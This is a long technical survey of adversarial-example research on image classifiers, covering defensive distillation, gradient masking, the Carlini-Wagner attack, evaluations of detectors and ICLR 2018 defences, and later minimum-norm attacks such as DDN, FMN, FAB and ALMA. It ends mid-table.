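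Papernot and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images at T = 100, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother around the images. But multiplying every logit by 100 also makes the gradient vanish, without moving the decision boundary.

This is gradient masking, the term Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) use in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. They show that such a model can still have adversarial examples. Their attacker sees only the labels that a distilled MNIST network assigns, and trains an ordinary substitute network on them. The attacker then runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and gives the resulting images to the distilled network. The direct white-box attack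 failed on the distilled network, but the black-box attack worked at all three temperatures they tried, 5, 10 and 100. A white-box attacker could have used the same method, so the direct attack failed because of a weakness in the attack itself.

JSMA has two versions, which fail for different reasons. Papernot and colleagues used the one that works with probabilities, which fails because of the rounding. The version that works with logits fails even though its gradients don't vanish. Carlini and Wagner point out that it treats a change in any logit as equally important, so it may reject a pixel that helps the target class because the pixel also raises the logit of a class with no chance of winning. They argue that larger logits magnify this flaw. However, multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change which pixels JSMA prefers, so if their explanation is right, distillation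 must also change the logits relative to one another.

### What the new attacks found

The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids the rounding problem because its misclassification term is a difference of logits, which never passes through the softmax. Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at T = 100 with the architectures from the original experiments. Their attacks succeeded on every image under all three norms. The next table compares average distances for random targets.

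| Norm and dataset | Undistilled | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| ℓ0, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| ℓ2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| ℓ∞, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

The ℓ0 results address the original claim most directly. JSMA almost always failed on the distilled MNIST network when allowed to change 112 pixels, while the new attack needed to change 19 on average, and 36 for the hardest target.

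Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". They describe the ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks as slightly worse on distilled networks and the ℓ∞ attack as about equal. This is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the average ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances both nearly double. The ℓ2 increase is similar for the easiest targets (0.17 to 0.36) and the hardest (0.51 to 0.92). (The listed fall from 0.0092 to 0.002 for the easiest ℓ∞ target is almost certainly a misprint, because 0.002 is half of one intensity level.) A test with a fixed ℓ2 limit of 0.45, between the two CIFAR-10 averages, could have shown a large gain in robust accuracy.

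The increase is small in practice and may not show that distillation helped. A perturbation of length 0.60 on a CIFAR-10 image is equivalent to changing each colour value by about 3 levels out of 255, which is very hard to see. All the distances are upper bounds, so the attack may have done worse on the distilled network. Two networks trained separately can also differ for reasons unrelated to distillation. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation between temperature and average ℓ2 distance (−0.05), while JSMA's success rate again fell rapidly as the temperature rose. They report no such test for CIFAR-10, where it would have been more useful. Distillation clearly doesn't provide the near-immunity its designers measured, but it may provide a modest benefit on CIFAR-10.

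### The transfer test

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer: an image made to fool one network also fools another. A robust network has to resist transferred examples, since otherwise an attacker can make them on a network that is easier to fool and reuse them.

Carlini and Wagner's test relies on κ, the constant that sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others. They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and attacked one of them with κ between 0 and 40. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When they replaced the second network with a distilled one, transfer still reached 100%, but only at κ = 40.

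Rounding in the defended network can't interfere with this test, because the attacker never differentiates that network. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) likewise concludes that, in general, transfer can get around a defence that hampers the search for adversarial examples but doesn't correct the wrong predictions. The higher κ needed for the distilled network is consistent with the somewhat longer distances in the direct attack. But a higher κ also produces larger perturbations, so a transfer rate has to be interpreted alongside their size. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a network may resist examples made for other networks and still have nearby adversarial examples of its own.

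### Whether breaking distillation took a new attack

Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation with a modified JSMA before they introduced the attack named after them, though later papers usually credit that attack with the break. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020), for example, states that distillation "was soon defeated by the Carlini-Wagner attack". The modified JSMA appeared in July 2016 in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). It divided the logits by T before the softmax and took gradients of the resulting probabilities. It also used a simpler rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. Against a distilled MNIST network at T = 100, it reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image by the paper's count.

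On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time, changing 45 pixels on average. It did better on the distilled network, but Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks.

Dividing the logits by T also makes the L-BFGS attack of 2013 work against distilled networks. The division doesn't change any classification, so an adversarial example for the rescaled network is also one for the original. L-BFGS also works if the attacker leaves the logits unscaled and replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits. Showing that distilled networks have adversarial examples therefore did not require the new optimiser, the change of variables or the search for c.

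Katzir and Elovici go further and claim that distillation could never stop simple targeted attacks. They build on a finding by Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, that distilled networks were as vulnerable as others to the targeted gradient sign method. This is a version of the fast gradient sign method that lowers the loss for a chosen class t.

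When the network is certain of the correct class, p_t is close to 0 and the slope of this loss with respect to the target's logit is close to −1, so the gradient does not vanish. In the untargeted attack, the slope with respect to the correct class's logit is p_y − 1, which rounds to 0. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) agrees with this, reporting that distilled networks had the largest gradients of the log probabilities for the classes not predicted, by many orders of magnitude, of all the models compared.

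Katzir and Elovici conclude that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks and unsuitable against targeted ones. Their own experiment suggests a different reading. They used a version of MNIST with only two classes and trained at T = 30. The untargeted attack mostly failed, while the targeted one succeeded. But with two classes, y and t, the two attacks move the image along these directions:

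untargeted: p_t · (∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓz_y)

targeted: p_y · (∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓz_y)

The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Both attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so in exact arithmetic they would produce the same image. The untargeted attack fails only because the computer rounds p_t to zero. The outcome therefore depends on whether the attacker's loss saturates, and an untargeted attack on the logits also avoids the problem.

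The claim about simple targeted attacks also conflicts with a result from Carlini and Wagner. They define the fast gradient sign method in its targeted form and report that it fails on distilled networks, even after dividing the logits by T, which they say they can't explain. The disagreement over the undivided logits may come partly from software, because a program that computes p_t before taking its logarithm loses the gradient when p_t rounds to zero, while one that computes the loss directly from the logits keeps it. This difference doesn't explain the failure after division. The fast gradient sign method is also a weak test, since its single step often missed random targets even on Carlini and Wagner's undistilled MNIST network. Katzir and Elovici plot logits but don't give success rates, so the results can't be compared directly.

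They also conclude, much more broadly, that blocking targeted attacks would require a network that can't learn, because learning and targeted attacks use the same gradients. But a large gradient for the target class doesn't guarantee an adversarial example nearby. The tiny adversarially trained network that Carlini, Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex had learned its task, and its nearest targeted adversarial examples were about four times as far away as they were without adversarial training.

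The Carlini-Wagner attack mainly improved measurement. On distilled MNIST networks, it found adversarial examples by changing about half as many pixels as the modified JSMA (19 against 36.4). It also worked well on undistilled networks, so researchers could use it to compare the two kinds of network fairly, which they could not do with the modified JSMA.

### The reply from distillation's designers

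Papernot and McDaniel's 2016 report on the fast gradient sign method is dated 19 July, days after Carlini and Wagner's note, and doesn't mention that note. Papernot and McDaniel (2017) responded in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepting that attackers can evade the original method both by transfer and by optimisation attacks like Carlini and Wagner's. They attributed the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking.

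A proposed variant of defensive distillation keeps the temperature T at 1 throughout, so the temperature does not cause the logits to grow. The first network classifies each training image 20 times with random neurons switched off, and the variation in its logits measures its uncertainty about the image. The second network has an extra outlier class, and its training labels give that class more probability when the first network was more uncertain. An attack fails if the second network assigns the adversarial image to its correct class or to the outlier class.

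On MNIST, the variant's accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an ordinary network. It handled a large share of the fast-gradient and JSMA examples with an ℓ2 length below 4. The optimisation attack could still succeed with κ between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel also transferred examples from defended and undefended networks, with results similar to those of the white-box attacks. They take this as a sign that the variant masks gradients less, which is reasonable, since the original method did far worse against transfer than against direct attack. They call the evaluation preliminary, and it covers only MNIST.

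### A benchmark for later defences

Carlini and Wagner proposed their attacks as a benchmark for future defences. They say that before trusting a new defence, designers should at least run a powerful attack directly on the defended model and show that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended model don't transfer to it. For the direct attack, they suggest starting with the ℓ2 version, because they expect a defence that stops it to stop the other two as well.

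Their July note advises designers to find out why an attack failed and to look for an argument that no one could adapt it to succeed. This advice is harder to turn into a standard test. Distillation had passed the tests its designers chose, but dividing the logits by a known constant was enough to make those same attacks succeed. A later defence could stop the Carlini-Wagner attack for an equally superficial reason, so a designer who runs only that benchmark could repeat the mistake.

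## Ten detectors and nine defences: the attack as a baseline in 2017 and 2018

The Carlini-Wagner attack quickly became a routine test for new defences. Carlini released code for all three versions, and attack libraries such as CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox added their own implementations. In early 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described testing against iterative attacks as standard practice and listed Carlini-Wagner as one of three examples. Carlini and Wagner had designed the attack themselves, but defence papers by other groups support this description. In May 2017, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) called the three versions the best known attacks to date and focused entirely on withstanding them.

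### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing runs a classifier on an image and on a simplified copy of it. Simplifying can mean allowing fewer intensity levels or applying a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. This should hardly change the classifier's probabilities for an ordinary photograph, but it may remove an adversarial perturbation. A large difference between the two sets of probabilities therefore suggests an attack.

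Xu and colleagues used Carlini's code both to train their networks and to attack them. They kept the default settings, except that they cut the ℓ2 attack's maximum iterations from 10,000 to 1,000. A 2×2 median filter reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from nearly 100% to between 1.1% and 5.7%, depending on the dataset and norm. On untargeted ℓ2 examples for CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 0% to 68%. As a detector, the method caught 99% of adversarial images on MNIST with 1.7% false alarms, and 95% on CIFAR-10 with 20% false alarms.

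The attacker in these experiments didn't know about the filter, which was applied only after the code had found adversarial images for the unfiltered network. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave adaptive attacks to later research, saying that such an attack "appears to be non-trivial". They also explain that the filter works so well because the attack changes the image as little as possible. At κ = 0, a slight disturbance can therefore push the image back across the boundary, which makes the attack a weak test of a filter.

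A month later, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the median filter as an extra layer of the network and ran the same kind of attack on the combination. It succeeded on every image in their sample of about 100. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance was 0.205 with the 2×2 filter and 0.214 without it, so the filter did not make the attack harder. On MNIST the filter helped slightly, raising the average distance from 1.38 to 1.57.

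Reducing the number of intensity levels was a stronger defence. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so He and colleagues ran the attack from several random starts and kept the closest image that still fooled the network after rounding. The average distance rose from 1.38 to 3.86 on MNIST with two levels, and from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10 with eight. They still consider these distances small. The true increase may be smaller, because their search had no gradient through the rounding step. The full detector, which combines rounding and filtering, was not much stronger than rounding alone.

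The longer paper, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), covers eleven attacks, six of them Carlini-Wagner variants. It reports detection rates of 98% on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every successful ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner example but only 21% of the fast-gradient-sign examples, whose perturbations were two to three times as long. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing removes small perturbations well but large ones poorly. If so, Carlini-Wagner examples are among the easiest for this detector to catch because their perturbations are so small, and a designer who tests only against them will overrate the detector.

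Xu and colleagues also ran the adaptive attack on their own MNIST model, with a much stricter detection threshold than He and colleagues had faced. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images, and the targeted attack succeeded on 44% and 24% for two choices of target. They objected that a success rate with no limit on distance does not measure robustness, and that many of the images looked suspicious. When they clipped the perturbations to 0.3 in ℓ∞, the untargeted success rate fell to 1%.

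The objection is fair, but clipping is not a fair test, so the 1% is weak evidence of what an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 could do. The attack minimised ℓ2 distance, and its largest pixel change averaged 0.79 before clipping. An attacker limited to 0.3 would search within that limit from the start.

Sharma and Chen (2018) later weakened the claim further in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. They got past the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by strengthening existing attacks, with little visible distortion. They advise designers to test against stronger attack settings.

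### Ten detectors

Feature squeezing was one of many attempts to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten others, from seven papers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the targeted ℓ2 attack and considered three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the bare classifier.
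- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data.

The zero-knowledge test uses the unmodified attack, and a detector should pass it easily. Even on this test, Carlini and Wagner judged six of the ten detectors significantly less effective than their designers believed. The table gives detection rates with false alarms in brackets, and average ℓ2 distances without and with the detector.

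| Detector | Unmodified attack | Attack adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST 98.5%; CIFAR-10 70% (40%) | MNIST 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network that inspects the image | MNIST 98%; poor on CIFAR-10 | MNIST 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Separate network that inspects hidden layers | CIFAR-10 81% (28%) | CIFAR-10 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Principal components of the pixels | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | broken |
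| Classifier limited to the first principal components | no result given | less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | MNIST 62% (37%); CIFAR-10 56% (40%) | not needed |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | fails on both | not needed |
| Density in the last hidden layer | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST 75%; CIFAR-10 95% | MNIST 2.05 → 3.68; CIFAR-10 about five times longer |
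| Blurring before classification | corrects 80% of minimal examples | no increase |

Several of these failures had gone unnoticed because the detectors were tested on weak attacks. The network that inspects hidden layers caught 99% of fast-gradient-sign and JSMA examples, but 81% of Carlini-Wagner examples with a high rate of false alarms. Another failure went unnoticed because of the dataset. Principal components separated adversarial digits from natural ones because the border pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks change them slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared on them.

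To adapt the attack, Carlini and Wagner needed a loss that falls only when the image both fools the classifier and evades the detector. When the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into one network with an additional class. The logit of this class is (D + 1) times the largest ordinary logit, where D is the detector's output and is positive when the detector flags an image. If the ordinary logits are 3, 1 and 0, the additional class has the largest logit, 4.5, when D = 0.5, but only 1.5, below the first class's 3, when D = −0.5. As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, an image that the combined network assigns to the target class has also passed the detector, so the standard attack can run on the combined network unchanged.

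The density detector needed a new term. It measures how close an image's values in the last hidden layer are to those of training images from the predicted class, and flags images with a low density K. Carlini and Wagner minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c·( f(x + δ) + g(x + δ) ), with g(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 )

where m is the median of −log K over the training images. The term g is zero once the image looks at least as typical as half of the training set. They first ran the ordinary attack, then started from its result and used the longer expression to escape the detector, which let them choose a different c for each stage. On MNIST the average distance rose to 3.81, at which people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 the extra term was unnecessary, because 80% of the unmodified adversarial images already had a higher density than the originals.

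The dropout detector shows how easily even an adapted attack can fail. It classifies an image about 30 times with random neurons switched off and flags the image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the additional-class method, with the variation in place of D, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The variation is calculated from probabilities, so no single c suited the whole search, as with the weak objectives in their original experiments. They then dropped the detector from the loss and summed the ordinary misclassification term over many fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off. An image that fools all the copies produces little variation. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

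A designer who stopped after the first attempt would have reported in good faith that the detector withstood an attacker with full knowledge. Carlini and Wagner still call dropout the only one of the ten detectors they did not completely break. It raised the average distance on CIFAR-10 to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little extra protection. To test this limited-knowledge case, Carlini and Wagner generated adversarial examples on one model and tried them on another, separately trained model, as they had with distillation. With the extra-class defence, 98% of the examples transferred, at an average distance of 5.3 compared with 5.1 for undefended models. With dropout, 90% of the MNIST examples transferred, and increasing the distance by 15% raised this to 98%.

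### Nine defences

In the second study, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for a form of gradient masking that follows from the way a defence is built. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits on the attacker stated in each defence's paper.

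The study distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step that can't be differentiated. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, an intensity of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising it to 0.69 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Raising it to 0.71 turns a seventh entry into a one, which may change the network's answer, but the gradient at 0.66 doesn't reflect this. To get around the problem, the attacker computes the network's answer with the real encoding but replaces the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.

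Defences that randomise the network or its input produce stochastic gradients. An attack that computes one gradient per step adjusts the image to fool one random draw, but the defence then classifies the image with another. Averaging the gradient over several draws at every step solves this. Ten draws were enough for a defence that randomly switches off neurons.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a long chain of computations before classifying. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, for instance, use a model of natural images to replace the input with a similar but more typical image. The gradient through such a chain is a product of many factors, so if each of 100 steps halves it, about 10⁻³⁰ of it remains. The attacker can also use BPDA here, or search over the images that the model can generate.

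In all three cases, the decision boundary is still close to the image but the attack fails to find the direction towards it, so the measured robust accuracy is far too high. The next table compares the accuracies that designers reported under their own attacks with those that Athalye and colleagues found.

| Defence | Reported | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
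| Image transformations such as quilting, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Some of the designers had tried to adapt their attacks to their defences. "Thermometer Encoding" introduced an attack that searched over the encoded values, but it was too weak. A network trained against this attack was less robust than one adversarially trained without the encoding, which kept about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing, considered an attack over more random patterns and dismissed it as computationally impossible, but averaging over a sample of the patterns was enough for the attack to succeed.

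Defense-GAN was only partly broken. Its designers had run the Carlini-Wagner attack through the entire defence with no limit on distance, and it fooled their most vulnerable model on 30% of images and their strongest on fewer than 5%. A working attack with no distance limit should succeed every time, so these results show that the search got stuck. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among those that the defence's image model can generate, at distances only about 40% larger than for an undefended network. These images would defeat a version of Defense-GAN that always found the closest image to its input that the model can generate. The real defence finds that image only approximately, and the error also disturbs the adversarial images. Against the real defence, BPDA succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy.

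The two defences without obfuscated gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it, cascade adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either. The claim for the cascade variant held up partly because it was so modest. The paper that introduced the variant reported only 16% accuracy in a proper test with a strong Carlini-Wagner attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%.

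### When passing the test becomes the claim

The baseline itself may partly explain why so many of the ICLR defences masked gradients. A designer who tests a new idea against a strong public attack will usually abandon it if it fails and publish it if it passes. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 ideas, two make a network robust, ten only mask gradients and the rest do nothing. The attack usefully removes the 88 that do nothing, but ten of the twelve that remain are false successes, and running the same attack again cannot separate them from the two robust ones. Athalye and colleagues describe the same process when they write that defences that appear to resist iterative attacks arose as these attacks became the standard test.

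Unequal access to code made the problem worse. Anyone could download the Carlini-Wagner attack and run it at its default settings, but an outsider who wanted to adapt it to a defence often had to rebuild that defence first. Code for seven of the ten detectors was unavailable, even on request. According to the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, rebuilding the ICLR defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

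The guide warns that running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, even if they are the best available, because their designers tuned them on existing models and a new defence may make them work badly. It recommends the Carlini-Wagner attack for ℓ2 and PGD for ℓ∞, but only as starting points. The evaluator should then ask why the defence might stop the attack and change the attack accordingly. The guide also notes that no attack is strongest on every model.

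The guide also lists symptoms of a failing attack, most of which Athalye and colleagues had already described. Something is wrong if:

- a single gradient step does better than many steps,
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one,
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed,
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, or
- an attack with no limit on distance succeeds less than 100% of the time.

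The last symptom would have exposed the Defense-GAN result. The second appeared in the thermometer paper itself, where adversarial images transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. These checks can reveal a broken attack, but an attack that passes them may still be weak.

For minimum-norm attacks, the guide recommends reporting either distances, as Carlini and Wagner had done, or success rates within a stated limit. It also recommends doubling the number of iterations to confirm that the result doesn't change. The guide asks researchers not to cite the detector study, as some readers had, as a reason to evaluate only against zero-knowledge attackers, who don't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner had included the zero-knowledge test only to show that some detectors fail even against such attackers, and they regret not making this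 explicit.

A checklist can also become a baseline. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) presents the guide's advice as principles that defenders and reviewers should follow. The guide warns against working through its checklist mechanically, because there are probably useless defences that would satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences do not. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) instead examines thirteen defences one at a time, using each one's paper and code to find reasons it might fail before designing an attack.

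## Faster minimum-norm attacks measured against Carlini-Wagner

The search for c makes the Carlini-Wagner attack slow, because every trial value needs its own run of the optimiser. With nine trial values and up to 10,000 iterations each, the ℓ2 attack can take 90,000 gradient steps per image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran it with these settings on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Many runs stopped early, but the attack still averaged 54,007 gradients per image on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. The ImageNet test took more than 35 hours on one graphics card.

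On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and that adversarially trained networks often needed larger values than ordinary ones. Fixing c in advance would take less computation, but this variation makes it hard to do well. The faster attacks therefore avoid choosing c. DDN and FMN adjust a limit on the perturbation's length, FAB follows the decision boundary, and ALMA changes the penalty weight during the attack.

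### Adjusting the radius

DDN, which stands for Decoupled Direction and Norm, is the attack that Rony and colleagues proposed in 2018. It keeps the perturbation at a chosen ℓ2 length ε, the radius of a sphere around the original image x. The gradient determines only the direction. In the untargeted version, each iteration computes the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and updates the perturbation in two steps:

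δ′ = δ + α · g/‖g‖₂

δ_new = ε · δ′/‖δ′‖₂

The attack updates the radius ε separately, multiplying it by 1 − γ before the next projection if the current image is misclassified and by 1 + γ otherwise. It then clips the pixels to the valid range and rounds them to 256 levels. After a fixed number of iterations, it returns the closest misclassified image it has found.

The linear example used earlier for the Carlini-Wagner attack, with the boundary at distance 2, shows how the radius changes. Rony and colleagues start with ε = 1 and use γ = 0.05. Leaving out clipping and rounding, the radii are:

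| Step | Radius | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | no |
| 14 | 1.980 | no |
| 15 | 2.079 | yes |
| 16 | 1.975 | no |
| 17 | 2.074 | yes |
| 45 | 2.002 | yes |
| 46 | 1.902 | no |
| 47 | 1.997 | no |

From step 15, the radius alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One decrease followed by one increase multiplies it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each success has a radius 0.25% smaller than the one before. By step 45, the attack is within about 0.1% of the true minimum without trying any values of c.

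The value γ = 0.05 is based on the smallest possible change to an image file, which shifts one value by 1/255. To find such a change within 100 iterations, the attack must be able to shrink the radius from 1 to below 1.5/255, which requires γ to be about 0.05.

DDN uses cross-entropy, the loss that did worst among the reliable objectives in Carlini and Wagner's experiment. Two of that loss's problems matter less in DDN. The loss has no upper limit, but DDN doesn't include a distance term that it could outweigh. The loss's gradient can also grow by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so Rony and colleagues rescale every gradient to length 1. Rescaling doesn't help if the computer has already rounded the gradient to zero, as it did with the distilled networks.

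*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the adaptive radius from ℓ2 to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Its attack, FMN, replaces cross-entropy with a difference of logits, L = z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, which is the CW loss with its sign reversed. L is negative when the image is misclassified, so FMN takes gradient steps that lower it. Pintor and colleagues chose this loss because saturation affects it less than it affects cross-entropy.

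FMN doesn't need a starting radius. Until it finds a misclassified image, it estimates the distance still to go by treating L as linear:

ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖∇L‖_q

Here q is the norm paired with p, which is 2 for ℓ2, 1 for ℓ∞ and ∞ for ℓ1. In the linear example, L is 4 and its gradient has length 2, so the first estimate is 4/2 = 2, which is the distance to the boundary. DDN needed 15 steps to cross the boundary. After the first success, FMN multiplies ε by 1 − γ or 1 + γ as DDN does, but γ decreases during the run, so the oscillations get smaller. When the current image is misclassified, FMN also caps the new ε at the smallest distance found so far.

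FMN's other main change is to the projection. DDN always rescales the perturbation to length ε, while FMN only shortens perturbations that are too long. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling stops an attack from exploring nearby images, especially under the sparse norms. For ℓ0, where ε is a number of pixels, FMN keeps the ε entries with the largest changes and resets the rest. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning FMN's settings, describes a version that starts with an infinite radius so that it doesn't restrict the first steps.

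### Following the boundary

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, builds on DeepFool's linear approximation. DeepFool stops once the label changes, so it has no reason to end up close to x. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, added a pull towards the original image and kept the search going after the first success. Each iteration has four steps:

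1. Treat the logits as linear around the current image x_k, and estimate the distance to the boundary with each wrong class l as |z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖_q. Choose the closest boundary.
2. Find the shortest valid move to that boundary from x_k, called δ_k, and from the original image x, called δ₀.
3. Combine the two: x_{k+1} = (1 − a)(x_k + ηδ_k) + a(x + ηδ₀), clipped to the valid range.
4. If x_{k+1} is misclassified, record its distance and move a tenth of the way back towards x.

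The weight a is ‖δ_k‖ / (‖δ_k‖ + ‖δ₀‖), with an upper limit of 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When x_k is near the boundary, a is small and the next image stays near x_k, where the linear approximation is most accurate. The factor η = 1.05 makes each move overshoot by 5%, which helps the attack cross a curved boundary. After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between its best image and x for the point where the two logits are equal. In the linear example, the first iteration reaches a distance of 2.1, and the final search reduces that to exactly 2.

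FAB uses differences of logits and their gradients instead of minimising a loss. Multiplying every logit by the same number scales the numerator and denominator of its distance formula equally, so the result does not change. PGD on the cross-entropy loss does depend on the scale of the logits, as Croce and Hein show with a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, PGD left the network with 90.2% accuracy. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB, with its usual settings, reduced accuracy on the original network to 0.3%.

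FAB's drawback is that it needs a gradient for every class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein use a targeted version that considers one wrong class per run but still counts any misclassification it finds as a success. AutoAttack includes FAB as one of its four attacks.

### Changing the weight during the run

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, kept the penalty but made its weight respond to the attack's progress. Their attack, ALMA, minimises

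D(x + δ, x) + P(h, ρ, μ)

where D is the distance and h is positive while the classification is correct. P is a penalty whose slope at h = 0 is the multiplier μ, which plays the role of c. The parameter ρ controls how fast the slope changes on either side. An ordinary augmented Lagrangian method solves this problem approximately for one μ, sets μ to the slope of P at the solution, and repeats. Rony and colleagues found that too slow, so ALMA updates μ after every gradient step.

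The chosen penalty has slope μ + 2μρh + ρ²h²/2 when h is positive and μ/(1 − ρh)² when h is negative. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.56 at h = 2/3 and 0.36 at h = −2/3. The weight therefore rises when the image is correctly classified and falls when it is misclassified, so that the distance term can move the image back toward the original.

Using these slopes directly made μ jump. ALMA instead takes a running average, weighting the old μ by 0.9 and the new slope by 0.1 in a 1,000-iteration run. In the example, μ rises from 1 to 1.16 after the correct classification or falls to 0.94 after the misclassification. On one MNIST image, averaging reduced the size of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also raises ρ by 20% if the attack has found no adversarial example and h has not improved by at least 5% in ten iterations.

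For h, Rony and colleagues use the DLR loss with its sign reversed, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, divided by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change this ratio. If the first class is correct, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give (3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = 2/3, and so do logits of 300, 100 and 0. Rony and colleagues chose this loss because very large or small logits can mask gradients when an attack uses the logit difference without the division.

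ALMA works with any distance that has a usable gradient, whereas DDN, FAB and FMN depend on projections or formulas specific to each norm. Rony and colleagues tried ALMA with two measures of how different images look to a person. CIEDE2000 compares colours, and LPIPS compares the internal responses of a neural network.

### Four comparisons on ordinary networks

Each attack's designers compared it with Carlini-Wagner under ℓ2, but with very different budgets. In the table, 9 × 10,000 means nine trial values of c with up to 10,000 iterations each.

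| Attack | Loss or logit term | Networks in the comparison | Carlini-Wagner budget | New attack's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
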